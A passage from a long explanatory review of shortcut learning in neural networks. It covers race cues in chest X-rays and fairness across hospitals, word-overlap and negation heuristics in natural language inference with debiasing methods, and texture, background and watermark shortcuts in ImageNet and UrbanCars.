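- The patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61.
- Age, sex, disease and build together gave 0.65.
- Clipping the brightest pixels, to remove differences in bone density, left the AUC at about 0.95.

The cue was also spread across the image. When Gichoya and colleagues divided the images into nine squares, a single square was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole picture. Networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. The team knew the cue was race but never isolated the features that revealed it, so they had nothing specific to mask. They concluded that making such models "colorblind" might be impossible.

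Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether the information about race lies in the shades of grey rather than the anatomy, and found that counting how many pixels have each shade is enough to identify race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) studied ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex well across institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The race predictions seemed to rely on known differences between the groups of patients. Race may therefore be easy to identify from some kinds of image but not others.

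That a network can recognise race does not mean that it uses race to diagnose.

### Fairness at a new hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested the remedy by training 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The networks covered four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race) and six training methods. They also trained networks on skin and eye images. They measured fairness by the difference between two groups in how often the model misses an illness. For an enlarged heart, an ordinarily trained network had a gap of 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those under 40.

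The researchers measured how much a network's features revealed about patients by freezing the features and training a simple classifier to predict a demographic attribute from them. Networks whose features predicted the attribute better tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the task of recognising a healthy X-ray, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. These correlations across networks suggest that demographic information contributed to the gaps, but cannot prove it.

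On new images from the same hospital, Group DRO and methods that hide the attribute closed much of the gap between groups with little loss of overall accuracy. However, the fairer networks often had larger calibration differences between groups, meaning that the same predicted probability could correspond to different actual rates of a condition in each group.

The researchers then tested the networks on five other chest X-ray datasets, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. For five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation was negative, so the networks with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. For three more, the correlation was positive but weak. In other cases fairness carried over almost perfectly, as it did for age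 in detecting fluid around the lungs.

A network trained at Stanford wrongly classified ill men and ill women as healthy equally often at that hospital. When it was tested in Boston, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and by 3.9 for women. Balancing the error rates at Stanford could not have prevented this gap, because they were already equal.

Removing demographic information did help at new hospitals, but measuring fairness at the original hospital was not a reliable way to check the result. Yang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a network using only data from the original hospital. Choosing the network whose features revealed least about patients' demographics gave smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. The training method that hides the demographic attribute also had the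 smallest average gap at other hospitals. The advantage is an average over 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute, so no single hospital can count on it. The tests at other hospitals covered only chest X-rays, and only one of the five datasets used in them records race.

### Tests of newer models

The gaps persist in newer and more general models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (March 2025) tested a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that can look for conditions it was not specifically trained to detect. On X-rays from another country, the rate of missed findings differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 of 48 findings. It differed by more than 20 points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 for 45 of the 48. These figures don't show what causes the gaps, and old and young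 patients differ in many ways besides age.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, looked for the cause by removing demographic information from the frozen features of several foundation models. For each patient characteristic, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the features from the characteristic, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new diagnostic classifier on what was left. If diagnoses had depended on the characteristic, the new classifier's AUC should be lower.

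The features predicted whether a patient was Black or White with an average AUC of 0.83, yet subtracting race lowered diagnostic AUC by only 0.0015. Subtracting heart failure, which the features predicted less accurately, lowered it by 0.018. Subtracting race also barely changed the AUC gap between the best- and worst-served racial groups, from 0.071 to 0.070. A more limited check at a second hospital gave similar results.

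On this evidence, race was easy to read from the features, but the classifiers barely used it. However, the method removes only what a linear formula can capture, and a more flexible network could still recover race from the altered features with an AUC of 0.91. Hospitals also commonly retrain such models for their own tasks, and Kim and colleagues note that the result may not hold after retraining.

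The gap in AUC may have been the wrong thing to explain. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, but a hospital must also choose a threshold, the score above which it treats a scan as positive. If a model raises every score in one group by the same small amount, the ranking and AUC within that group stay the same, but more of its healthy patients score above the threshold.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models. Within each of two hospitals, none of the models had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups. But at the shared threshold, 107 models had significantly different false-alarm rates between these groups in one hospital, with a median difference of 12 per 100 healthy X-rays. In the other hospital, 54 models did, with a median difference of 6. Training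 on racially balanced data, or on medical reports without demographic terms, did not change the pattern. It appeared even when the features came from an untrained network with random weights.

This helps to reconcile Kim's results with Yang's, since Yang and colleagues measured errors at a threshold and Kim and colleagues mainly measured ranking. It also suggests that adjusting the threshold for each group could fix the problem with less work than retraining, though Lotfinia and colleagues did not test any fix. Yang and colleagues compared debiased and ordinary networks at a range of new hospitals, which neither 2026 study does. The newer work therefore weakens the case that race acts as a shortcut in diagnosis, but it does not overturn the finding that networks that reveal less about patients are, on average, fairer at new hospitals.

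*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links AI's recognition of race to how technicians take the X-ray. Using separate thresholds for different views, such as those with the beam entering from the front or the back, reduced the gap in missed diagnoses between racial groups without removing race as a cue.

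## Language inference: word overlap, negation and other listed heuristics

Cues in text are easier to name than cues in an X-ray, because anyone can read the sentences and a short program can count the words. In research on *natural language inference*, one group worked out which shortcuts models were likely to take and then built a test to check. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they are related. If the premise is "Angry tourists helped the lawyer", then "Tourists helped the lawyer" is an *entailment*, "Nobody helped the lawyer" is a *contradiction*, and "The lawyer thanked the tourists" is *neutral*, because the premise leaves open whether it is true.

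### Where the list came from

Most of this research used two datasets: SNLI, with about 570,000 sentence pairs, and MultiNLI, with about 430,000 from a wider range of sources. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each answer. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) explains how this created shortcuts. Workers could easily write a contradiction by adding "not" or "never" to the premise, or a neutral sentence by adding a reason beginning with "because".

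In 2018 two research groups showed that models could often get the answer from the hypothesis alone. He and colleagues trained a model that never saw the premise, and it was right for 61.8% of SNLI pairs and 52.5% of MultiNLI pairs. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 35%. Researchers found the negation cue by checking the data statistically. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, note that the ten words most indicative of contradiction in SNLI included "nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty".

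Word overlap has a different history. By 2018 several studies had found signs that models treat shared words as evidence of entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, turned this suspicion into three specific heuristics that they expected models to use:

- *Lexical overlap*: a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words. This wrongly derives "The lawyer visited the doctors" from "The doctors visited the lawyer".
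- *Subsequence*: a premise implies any unbroken run of its words. This derives "The lawyer danced" from "The senator near the lawyer danced".
- *Constituent*: a premise implies any complete grammatical unit within it. This derives "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

They had two reasons to expect this. First, the training data favoured the heuristics. In MultiNLI they counted 2,158 pairs where lexical overlap gives the right answer and only 261 where it doesn't. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that is missing from the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut and still rely on lexical overlap elsewhere. Second, the models of the time seemed suited to the heuristics. Some ignored word order, some processed words in sequence and some used a grammatical tree.

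### The HANS test

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) from 30 templates, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each. Each heuristic gives the right answer on five templates and the wrong answer on five others. They chose the vocabulary so that all the sentences were plausible. A model that followed the heuristics would always answer "entailment", scoring 100% on the half of the pairs where the heuristics are right and 0% on the half where they are wrong.

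They tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The strongest was BERT, which Google had first trained on a huge amount of general text. The last three columns give accuracy on the HANS pairs where the heuristic is wrong, for which guessing would score 50%:

| Model | How it reads a sentence | MultiNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | Ignores word order | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
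| ESIM | Word by word | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | As a grammatical tree | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | All words together | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

On the pairs where the heuristics give the right answer, every model scored at least 93%. The prediction therefore held for all three heuristics, though it wasn't made blind, because two of the researchers had already tried one kind of sentence in a pilot study. Model design mattered less than the researchers had expected, since every design failed on every heuristic.

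HANS was hard but fair, since three linguists got 97% right and crowd workers got 76%. The crowd workers were about as accurate on entailments as on non-entailments. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to almost 100%, so the model could learn to classify these sentences from suitable data. Results were mixed on templates left out of the extra data. Accuracy on non-entailments beginning with words such as "probably" rose from 8% to 84%, but accuracy on entailments with a passive premise fell from 100% to 0%, probably because the passive sentences in the extra data were non-entailments.

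He He's talk *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (2022) suggests that HANS may exaggerate how much word overlap matters in ordinary text. A BERT model was right on 12.9% of the non-entailments in HANS but on 82.5% of high-overlap non-entailments taken from MultiNLI. For RoBERTa-large, a larger model, the figures were 56.2% and 93.6%. Hand-made sentences can contain constructions that a model has hardly seen, so it may fail because it never learned them rather than because it relies on shared words. The MultiNLI pairs may instead understate how much overlap matters, because many probably contain a negation that makes them easy.

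### Product-of-experts debiasing

Deleting a cue is often impossible in language. Without the negation, "I don't love dogs" means something else, so a model needs the word even though the word alone doesn't settle the answer. He and colleagues and, at the same time, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, therefore left the text alone and changed how the model learned from it. Their method, called *product of experts*, has three steps:

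1. Train a weak model that sees only the named cue. For word overlap, Clark and colleagues used a simple classifier with five measures, such as whether every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise.
2. Freeze the weak model and train the main model alongside it. For each training pair, multiply the two models' probabilities for each answer, rescale the results so that they add up to one, and use them to calculate the loss. Adjust only the main model.
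3. Discard the weak model and use the main model on its own.

In symbols, the combined probability of answer c is

$$\hat p(c) = \frac{p(c)\,b(c)}{\sum_k p(k)\,b(k)}$$

where p is the main model's probability, b is the weak model's, and the sum runs over the three answers.

Suppose 80% of hypotheses with a negation are contradictions, 10% are neutral and 10% are entailments. A weak model that uses only the negation will learn these probabilities. A 2022 talk by He gives two examples. The negation is a correct cue for the contradiction between "I love dogs" and "I don't love dogs", but it is misleading for "The bird is red" and "The bird is not green", where the first sentence entails the second.

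At first the main model gives each answer a probability of one third, so the combined probabilities equal the weak model's. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 for the dogs and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 for the bird. In ordinary training both would be −ln(1/3) = 1.10. The main model can therefore reduce the loss only a little on the dogs, which the cue explains, and much more on the bird, which is the exception.

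If the main model learns the same rule as the weak one, the products for the dogs are 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for contradiction and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for each of the other answers. After rescaling, contradiction gets 0.97 and the loss falls to 0.03. For the bird, entailment gets only 0.015 and the loss rises to 4.19. Since 80% of the pairs fit the cue, the average loss rises from 0.64 to 0.86. In ordinary training, learning this rule would have lowered the average loss from 1.10 to 0.64. With the weak model present, the main model does better to learn something else, such as that a red bird is not green.

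The method assumes that, once the answer is known, the cue carries no information about the rest of the input. Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by adding a second marker to show when the cue was unreliable. On those examples, the main model learned to cancel out the weak model's prediction. It gave the answer suggested by the cue an average probability of 22.5%, compared with about 33% for an unbiased model. The method also needs training pairs where the cue is wrong, because otherwise the weak model accounts for every answer and leaves the main model nothing to learn.

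Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS as a whole from 62.4% to 67.9%, but lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI from 84.2% to 83.0%. Always answering "entailment" scores 50% on HANS. A simpler method, which gives an example less weight the better the weak model predicts it, did slightly better than product of experts on both datasets, with 69.2% on HANS and 83.5% on MultiNLI.

### Results on other cues and other datasets

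Like Waterbirds, HANS tests only the cue that the remedy targets. He et al. compared weak models built around different cues. One used hand-picked features, including shared words and negation. Another used only the hypothesis, so it could not measure word overlap. They measured success by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a model finds most of the non-entailments and mislabels few entailments as non-entailments. On the lexical-overlap pairs in HANS, the hand-picked features raised BERT's F1 from 7.8 to 70.9, and the hypothesis-only model raised it to 79.8.

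For the other two heuristics, the hand-picked features worked better, scoring 41.2 versus 23.7 on subsequences and 61.0 versus 40.8 on constituents. Still, a remedy aimed at one shortcut clearly reduced reliance on another. Perhaps the same training pairs are easy to guess in several ways, so giving them less influence weakens several shortcuts at once.

Naming the right cue helped less with negation. One test by other researchers adds phrases such as "false is not true", which don't change the correct answer. Ordinary BERT had an F1 of 2.4 for the entailments in this test. The hand-picked features, which included negation, raised it only to 4.3, while a weak model that saw all the words without their order raised it to 17.9. He et al. suggested that the odd phrases may also affect models in other ways.

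Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, built a weak model without naming a cue. It is a copy of the main model trained on very few examples, 2,000 for MultiNLI. They expected this model to learn mainly surface patterns, so the pairs it gets right with high confidence are probably those that a shortcut can solve. Product of experts reached 68.5% on HANS with this weak model, compared with 67.9% with one built around overlap.

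They then took models trained on MultiNLI and tested them on four other inference datasets. The remedy here was confidence regularisation, which discourages the main model from being very sure about pairs that the weak model finds easy. The table gives accuracy after ordinary training and the change in percentage points after debiasing:

| Test set | Ordinary training | Overlap named | No cue named |
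|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.5% | +7.6 | +6.2 |
| SICK | 55.2% | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| RTE | 63.6% | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 58.6% | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| SciTail | 65.4% | +1.4 | +0.4 |

The ordinary model scored 84.5% on MultiNLI and an average of 60.7% on the four datasets other than HANS, a drop of about 24 points. Debiasing against overlap recovered 0.4 points, or less than 2% of the drop. Debiasing without a named cue recovered 1.1 points, or less than 5%. These percentages understate the harm from shortcuts, because the debiased models still made many mistakes on HANS. Much of the drop may also come from harder sentences or different labelling rules. Even so, overlap was a real shortcut but explained little of the measured drop on other data.

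Utama and colleagues' method needs no list, but it assumes that models learn shortcuts early. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, found some support for this in images. They trained a network on pairs of stacked pictures, where both pictures predicted the answer, and then blanked out the top one. Accuracy stayed at about 99% if the top picture had been harder to learn than the bottom one, but fell to about chance if it had been easier. A weak model trained on 2,000 examples could still miss a shortcut that takes longer to learn, but not as long as the intended rule.

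### Debiased models still encode the cue

Mendelson and Belinkov found that debiased BERT models carried more information about the cue than an ordinary one. They used a probe, the kind of simple classifier that Yang and colleagues used to read demographics from X-ray features, to tell whether every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. The probe was right 88.8% of the time for the ordinary MultiNLI model and 91% to 94% of the time for the debiased models.

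The study also measured how compactly the probe could encode the correct labels, where a higher number means the cue is easier to extract. Debiasing one model raised this measure from 3.2 to 4.9 and raised accuracy on the lexical-overlap non-entailments in HANS from 38.9% to 74.0%. In most comparisons, the models that did better on tests against a cue also had features from which the cue was easier to extract. The evidence is uneven, since each comparison covered only six to eight models and the correlations ranged from −0.26, for negation on MultiNLI, to 0.76. On SNLI, two methods improved results on HANS while making overlap harder to extract.

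This does not mean that debiasing failed, since a model may encode a cue without using it, as with race in chest X-rays. Noticing that the words match may also help a model see that "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors", if it then checks who visited whom. A talk by He reports that removing overlap information from a model's features can also remove information it needs for the task. To check a remedy, a developer has to change the cue in the input and see whether the answer changes.

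### Searching without a list

*UNMASK*, published in August 2026, does this for cues it finds itself. A large language model reads training examples without their answers and proposes surface patterns, each written as a one-line program that returns true or false for any example. This produced 625 candidates for MultiNLI. Removing faulty and duplicate ones left 172, and statistical tests on separate parts of the data narrowed these to ten clearly linked to an answer.

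Six of the ten were already on researchers' lists: three versions of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis, clashing words such as "never" in only one of the sentences, and a hypothesis much longer than the premise. The other four also involve negation or absolute words, for example "always" in the premise and "never" in the hypothesis. The search found no new kind of shortcut, which suggests that the researchers' lists were good. But the language model's training data probably included discussion of MultiNLI's shortcuts, so the check was not fully independent. The method also cannot find cues such as topic or style, which do not fit into a one-line program.

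A language model rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer. A program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the answer. If the classifier's probability for the answer linked to the pattern then falls significantly, the classifier is counted as using the pattern. BERT used nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, used six. Removing an overlap pattern lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 percentage points, and removing negation lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8. These figures are upper limits on each pattern's effect, because one edit often removes several patterns at once.

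The pattern most strongly linked to an answer was "always" or a similar word followed by "never" or "no", but it failed the test for both models. Its measured effect was about 7 points, similar to that of some patterns that passed, so it may have failed because there were too few examples.

Using the confirmed patterns to debias BERT, with a variant of product of experts, raised its accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points to 65.0%. Accuracy on SNLI hardly changed, from 80.1% to 80.0%. Crowd workers wrote SNLI in much the same way as MultiNLI, so it probably contains the same shortcuts, and a model that stops relying on them gains no accuracy there.

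The search added more on a dataset of online comments, where the task is to detect abuse. The dataset's makers had labelled mentions of eight demographic groups. *UNMASK* found patterns covering six of the eight without seeing those labels, but missed men and women. It also found three patterns outside the labels: frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot". The insults had the largest effect on the classifiers, but an insult is often what makes a comment abusive. Somebody still has to decide which of the patterns are unwanted. (In the preference data used to train reward models, the same search found length and formatting cues.)

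### Newer language models

BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, so these results do not show whether current language models still use these shortcuts. Larger models of that generation did better on HANS without any debiasing. In results shown in He's talk, accuracy rose from 62.5% for the basic BERT to 77.1% for RoBERTa-large. The improvement depended on the few hundred examples in MultiNLI that contradict the overlap rule, and accuracy on HANS fell when researchers removed them from the training data. In 2022, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* still included HANS in its tests of a 530-billion-parameter language model.

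Today's chatbots can answer inference questions without being tuned on MultiNLI, so they are less likely to copy its crowd workers' habits, and they would probably handle most of the short sentences in HANS easily. They may still pick up shortcuts in other ways. He's talk describes experiments in which GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned to classify film reviews from a few examples in its prompt. When a cue such as punctuation matched the answer in every example, GPT-3 did much worse on reviews where the cue pointed to the wrong answer. The drop was smaller when the labels were "positive" and "negative" instead of 1 and 0.

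## Photographs: texture, background, corruption and an unlisted watermark

Most research on shortcuts in photographs uses ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories, such as goldfish, pencil sharpener and carton. By the late 2010s, neural networks were close to human accuracy on ImageNet's own test pictures but made many more mistakes on pictures from elsewhere. Researchers thought the likely causes included noise, blur, fog and snow, which can spoil an image, and that networks may rely on an object's surface texture or background instead of its shape. Computers can simulate spoiled images and changes in texture or background, which makes it easy to train a network against each problem and measure progress. It was less clear whether this training would help with new photographs.

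### Simulated damage and new photographs

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. For the synthetic conditions, they altered ImageNet pictures by adding noise or fog, repainting them in an artistic style, or making tiny changes calculated to fool a network (adversarial attacks). The natural conditions used unaltered pictures from new sources. One natural test set, ImageNetV2, came from an attempt to repeat ImageNet's original collection process. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the models all did worse on ImageNetV2. Nobody had chosen how the two sets would differ, so ImageNetV2 is closer to a real test of foresight than Waterbirds is.

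A model that is more accurate on ImageNet is usually more accurate on new pictures too, even if its developers did nothing about shortcuts. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to 78 ordinary models that predicts accuracy on the new pictures from accuracy on ImageNet. They defined a model's *effective robustness* as its distance above that curve:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

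Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on ImageNet, acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the new pictures, and β is the curve. If the curve predicts 65% for a model and the model scores 67%, its effective robustness is 2 percentage points.

Most models trained to withstand synthetic changes were no further above the curve on natural test sets than ordinary models. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to simulated damage, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Training on much larger and more varied image collections was the only approach that helped on several natural test sets, and the gains were small. In the best case, a model lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 where the curve predicted a loss of 8.6. Another model, trained on 300 times as many images as ImageNet contains, did no better than the curve predicted.

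Training against adversarial attacks made models more consistent between neighbouring video frames, by 6.7 points more than the curve predicted on one test set. But these models were much less accurate to begin with, so they still scored 8.5 points lower on those frames than ordinary models of the same design.

In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues disputed the general conclusion. They collected 30,000 drawings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. An ordinary ResNet-50, a standard image network, misclassified 7.9% of photographs in these categories and 63.9% of the renditions. The best remedy, mixing distorted copies of the training pictures into the training data, lowered the error rate on renditions to 53.2%, closing about a fifth of the 56-point gap. Repainting the training pictures in artistic styles, a remedy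 aimed at texture, closed about a tenth. The researchers also collected 1,000 photographs that were blurry to begin with. Every type of remedy that helped with simulated damage helped with these too.

The same remedies did almost nothing in another of their tests, on pictures of shopfronts from Google Street View. The researchers trained networks on recent pictures from North America, then tested them on pictures that differed in one respect at a time. An older camera or an earlier year raised the error rate by at most 1.4 percentage points, but pictures from France raised it from 27.2% to 56.7%. The best remedy reduced that to 55.4%, and repainting the training pictures raised it to 59.3%. In a test on clothing, where the new pictures differed in zoom, viewpoint and how much of the garment was visible, no remedy closed much of the gap.

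The two groups disagree less about the facts than about how to describe them. Taori and colleagues also tested the best remedy on the renditions, and found it 11.2 points above their curve. The remedies worked when the new pictures differed from the old ones in roughly the way researchers had simulated, as blurry photographs and drawings do. They failed when the difference was French architecture, or whatever it is that separates ImageNetV2 from ImageNet. The skin-lesion networks followed a similar pattern, improving most clearly on collections that shared the listed artifacts. (Not all of the drop on ImageNetV2 need come from cues, either. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that correcting for how its makers selected the pictures shrinks the drop from at least 11 points to 3.6.)

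### Was texture the right thing to name?

The worry about texture began with a 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and others. They made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. A network's *shape bias* is the share of its correct answers that name the shape rather than the texture. People score 0.96 on average, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.21. The obvious inference was that networks would generalise better if they relied on shape, as people do.

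Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested this on 48 networks that shared the ResNet-50 design and differed only in training. Earlier comparisons had often mixed designs, so gains from a better design could be mistaken for gains from a better bias. A stronger shape bias went with lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, almost without exception. It also went with moderately better recognition of drawings and sketches, at least among networks without adversarial training, which makes sense because sketches lack textures such as fur. Shape bias didn't predict how well networks recognized pictures with simulated damage.

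Very fine detail in a picture is nearly meaningless to a person once the rest of the picture is gone, and many people would have listed it among the first cues to remove. Yet Gavrikov and Keuper found that networks that could use a little of this detail did better on most tests, except against adversarial attacks. The result is a correlation, and the researchers worry that the fine detail may contain a shortcut that all the test sets share.

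Researchers also dispute whether the networks preferred texture in the first place. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that texture covers the background as well as the object in the 2019 pictures, so they contain more texture than shape. The "texture" also carries colour and bits of outline. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that people agreed much less about what the textures were than about the shapes, with a kappa of 0.29 compared with 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

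Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time. When they smoothed away texture, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut each picture into nine squares and shuffled them, which destroys the overall outline, it kept 83%. With 36 squares, which also breaks up parts such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. These results suggest that the network depended on the shapes of small parts, which "texture" describes poorly.

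The comparison was uneven, though, because by the researchers' own measures this kind of smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape. A harsher filter might have made texture look more important. This imbalance is less likely to explain their other finding, that networks for medical images depended most on colour and networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. A list of suspect cues drawn up for everyday photographs may not suit another field.

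### Two shortcuts at once

Waterbirds and most benchmarks like it have one built-in shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each picture shows a car in the middle, a scene behind it and another object to its right. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. In the training pictures, 95% of city cars have a city background, such as an alley, and 95% have a city object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds and objects, such as field roads and cows, in the same proportions.

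The two cues are independent of each other for a given type of car, so the share of each combination comes from multiplying:

- usual background and usual object: 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%
- unusual background, usual object: 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%
- usual background, unusual object: 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%
- both unusual: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

Only one training picture in 400 contradicts both shortcuts. The table shows a ResNet-50's results after different kinds of training. The first column of figures shows accuracy on the training mix of combinations, and the others show how many percentage points that accuracy falls when one or both cues are unusual.

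| Training | Cues labelled | Training mix | Background unusual | Object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Domain-independent | Both | 89.0% | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

Models trained in the ordinary way used both shortcuts. When only one is misleading, the other still points to the right answer, which limits the drop in accuracy. When both mislead, accuracy falls below 30%, far worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two types of car.

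Group DRO with labels for only the background cut the background gap from about 15 points to 4, but the object gap rose from 11 points to 27. Labelling only the object had the opposite effect. Three other methods that use labels showed the same tradeoff.

This happens because Group DRO with background labels divides the training pictures into four groups, one for each pairing of car type and background, and the object matches the car 95% of the time in every group. A network that looked only at the object would therefore be right for 95% of each group, including the worst. The training objective does little to discourage this, and a developer who checked worst-group accuracy on such data with the available labels would see an excellent score.

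The remedy helped when both cues were unusual, raising accuracy by about 11 points. But the figures in the table imply that, on a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations, group DRO would average about 75% with either cue labelled alone, compared with about 74% for ordinary training. Labelling one cue therefore mostly shifted errors from some combinations to others. With both cues labelled, group DRO would average about 84%.

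Domain-independent training, which gives the network a separate set of outputs for each value of the labelled cues, would reach about 88% on that test set. It nearly closed all three gaps but lost 8.6 points of accuracy on the ordinary mix. Another method, which discards pictures until all the groups are the same size, also had small gaps, but it discarded so many that its accuracy on the ordinary mix fell to 71.1%. A complete list of cues therefore worked in this experiment, though with a loss of accuracy on the ordinary mix, and half a list helped group DRO very little.

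### The watermark on the cartons

Li and colleagues had built both UrbanCars shortcuts themselves, but in ImageNet they found one that nobody had added on purpose. Many of the training pictures of cartons have a faint watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact there. None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's standard test set has one. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 48% of the cartons in the test set, compared with 76% of test pictures overall, and maps of which pixels influenced its answers highlighted the watermark in the training pictures.

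To test this, the researchers put a transparent watermark of the Chinese word for "shortcut" on every test picture. The network's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, while its accuracy across all 1,000 categories fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The characters differed from those in the training pictures, so the network had learned to respond to the presence of such a mark rather than to its text.

The first result is better evidence of a shortcut than the second. Covering a carton with writing shouldn't make it easier to recognise, but a watermark hides part of an object, so accuracy should fall a little whatever the network has learned. Across all the test pictures, the average probability that the network gave to "carton" rose from almost nothing to about 7.6%. That is a big jump for one category in a thousand, but too small to account for a loss of nearly 27 points. Much of the loss probably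 came from the mark hiding part of the object or being unfamiliar.

Newer and larger models also relied on the watermark, but less. The models that Li and colleagues compared lost 10.7 points on average, and the most accurate one lost 3.1. CLIP, a kind of model trained to match pictures from the web with their captions, lost 3.6 to 4.9 points depending on the version, and its accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points. The researchers found similar watermarked cartons in a public web collection used to train some versions of CLIP, so more data from the web may contain more copies of the same shortcut.

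The watermark was missing from the list of cues, although many people had thought about that list for years. ImageNet was the most studied image collection in the field, and researchers had examined texture, background and many kinds of simulated damage. Knowing about cartons would not have helped anyone guess the watermark, but someone who looked through a few dozen of the training pictures could have seen it.

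Training against the listed cues didn't reduce reliance on the watermark and may have increased it. A ResNet-50 trained entirely on repainted pictures, to stop it relying on texture, gained 52 points on cartons when the watermark appeared, compared with 40 for the ordinary network. In a tighter comparison, the researchers kept the network's features fixed and retrained only its last layer. The gain was 30 points after ordinary training, 36 after training against texture and 36 after training against backgrounds. Repainting a picture leaves the watermark visible or makes it stand out more, which would explain the increase. But ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per category, so a difference of 6 points is three cartons. The evidence that training against one cue increases reliance on another is much stronger for UrbanCars.

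Once somebody had named the watermark, it was easy to deal with. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer on pictures with watermarks added at random. The loss of accuracy on watermarked pictures shrank from 25.4 points to 5.8, and the gain on cartons from 30 points to 14. (Practice with watermarks would also help a network see past them, so not all of that improvement comes from breaking the link with cartons.)

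### A remedy for several known shortcuts

Training against several cues at once is awkward because the remedies can interfere. Li and colleagues' answer was to stop asking one classifier to cope with everything. Their method, called Last Layer Ensemble, works as follows:

1. For each known shortcut, make altered copies of the training pictures that disturb that cue, for example by repainting textures, swapping backgrounds or adding watermarks.
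2. Train a separate last layer on each kind of altered picture, and one more on the unaltered pictures. All of them use the same features from the rest of the network.
3. Train another small classifier to recognise which alteration a picture has had.
4. For a new picture, use that classifier's answer to decide how much weight each of the last layers gets.

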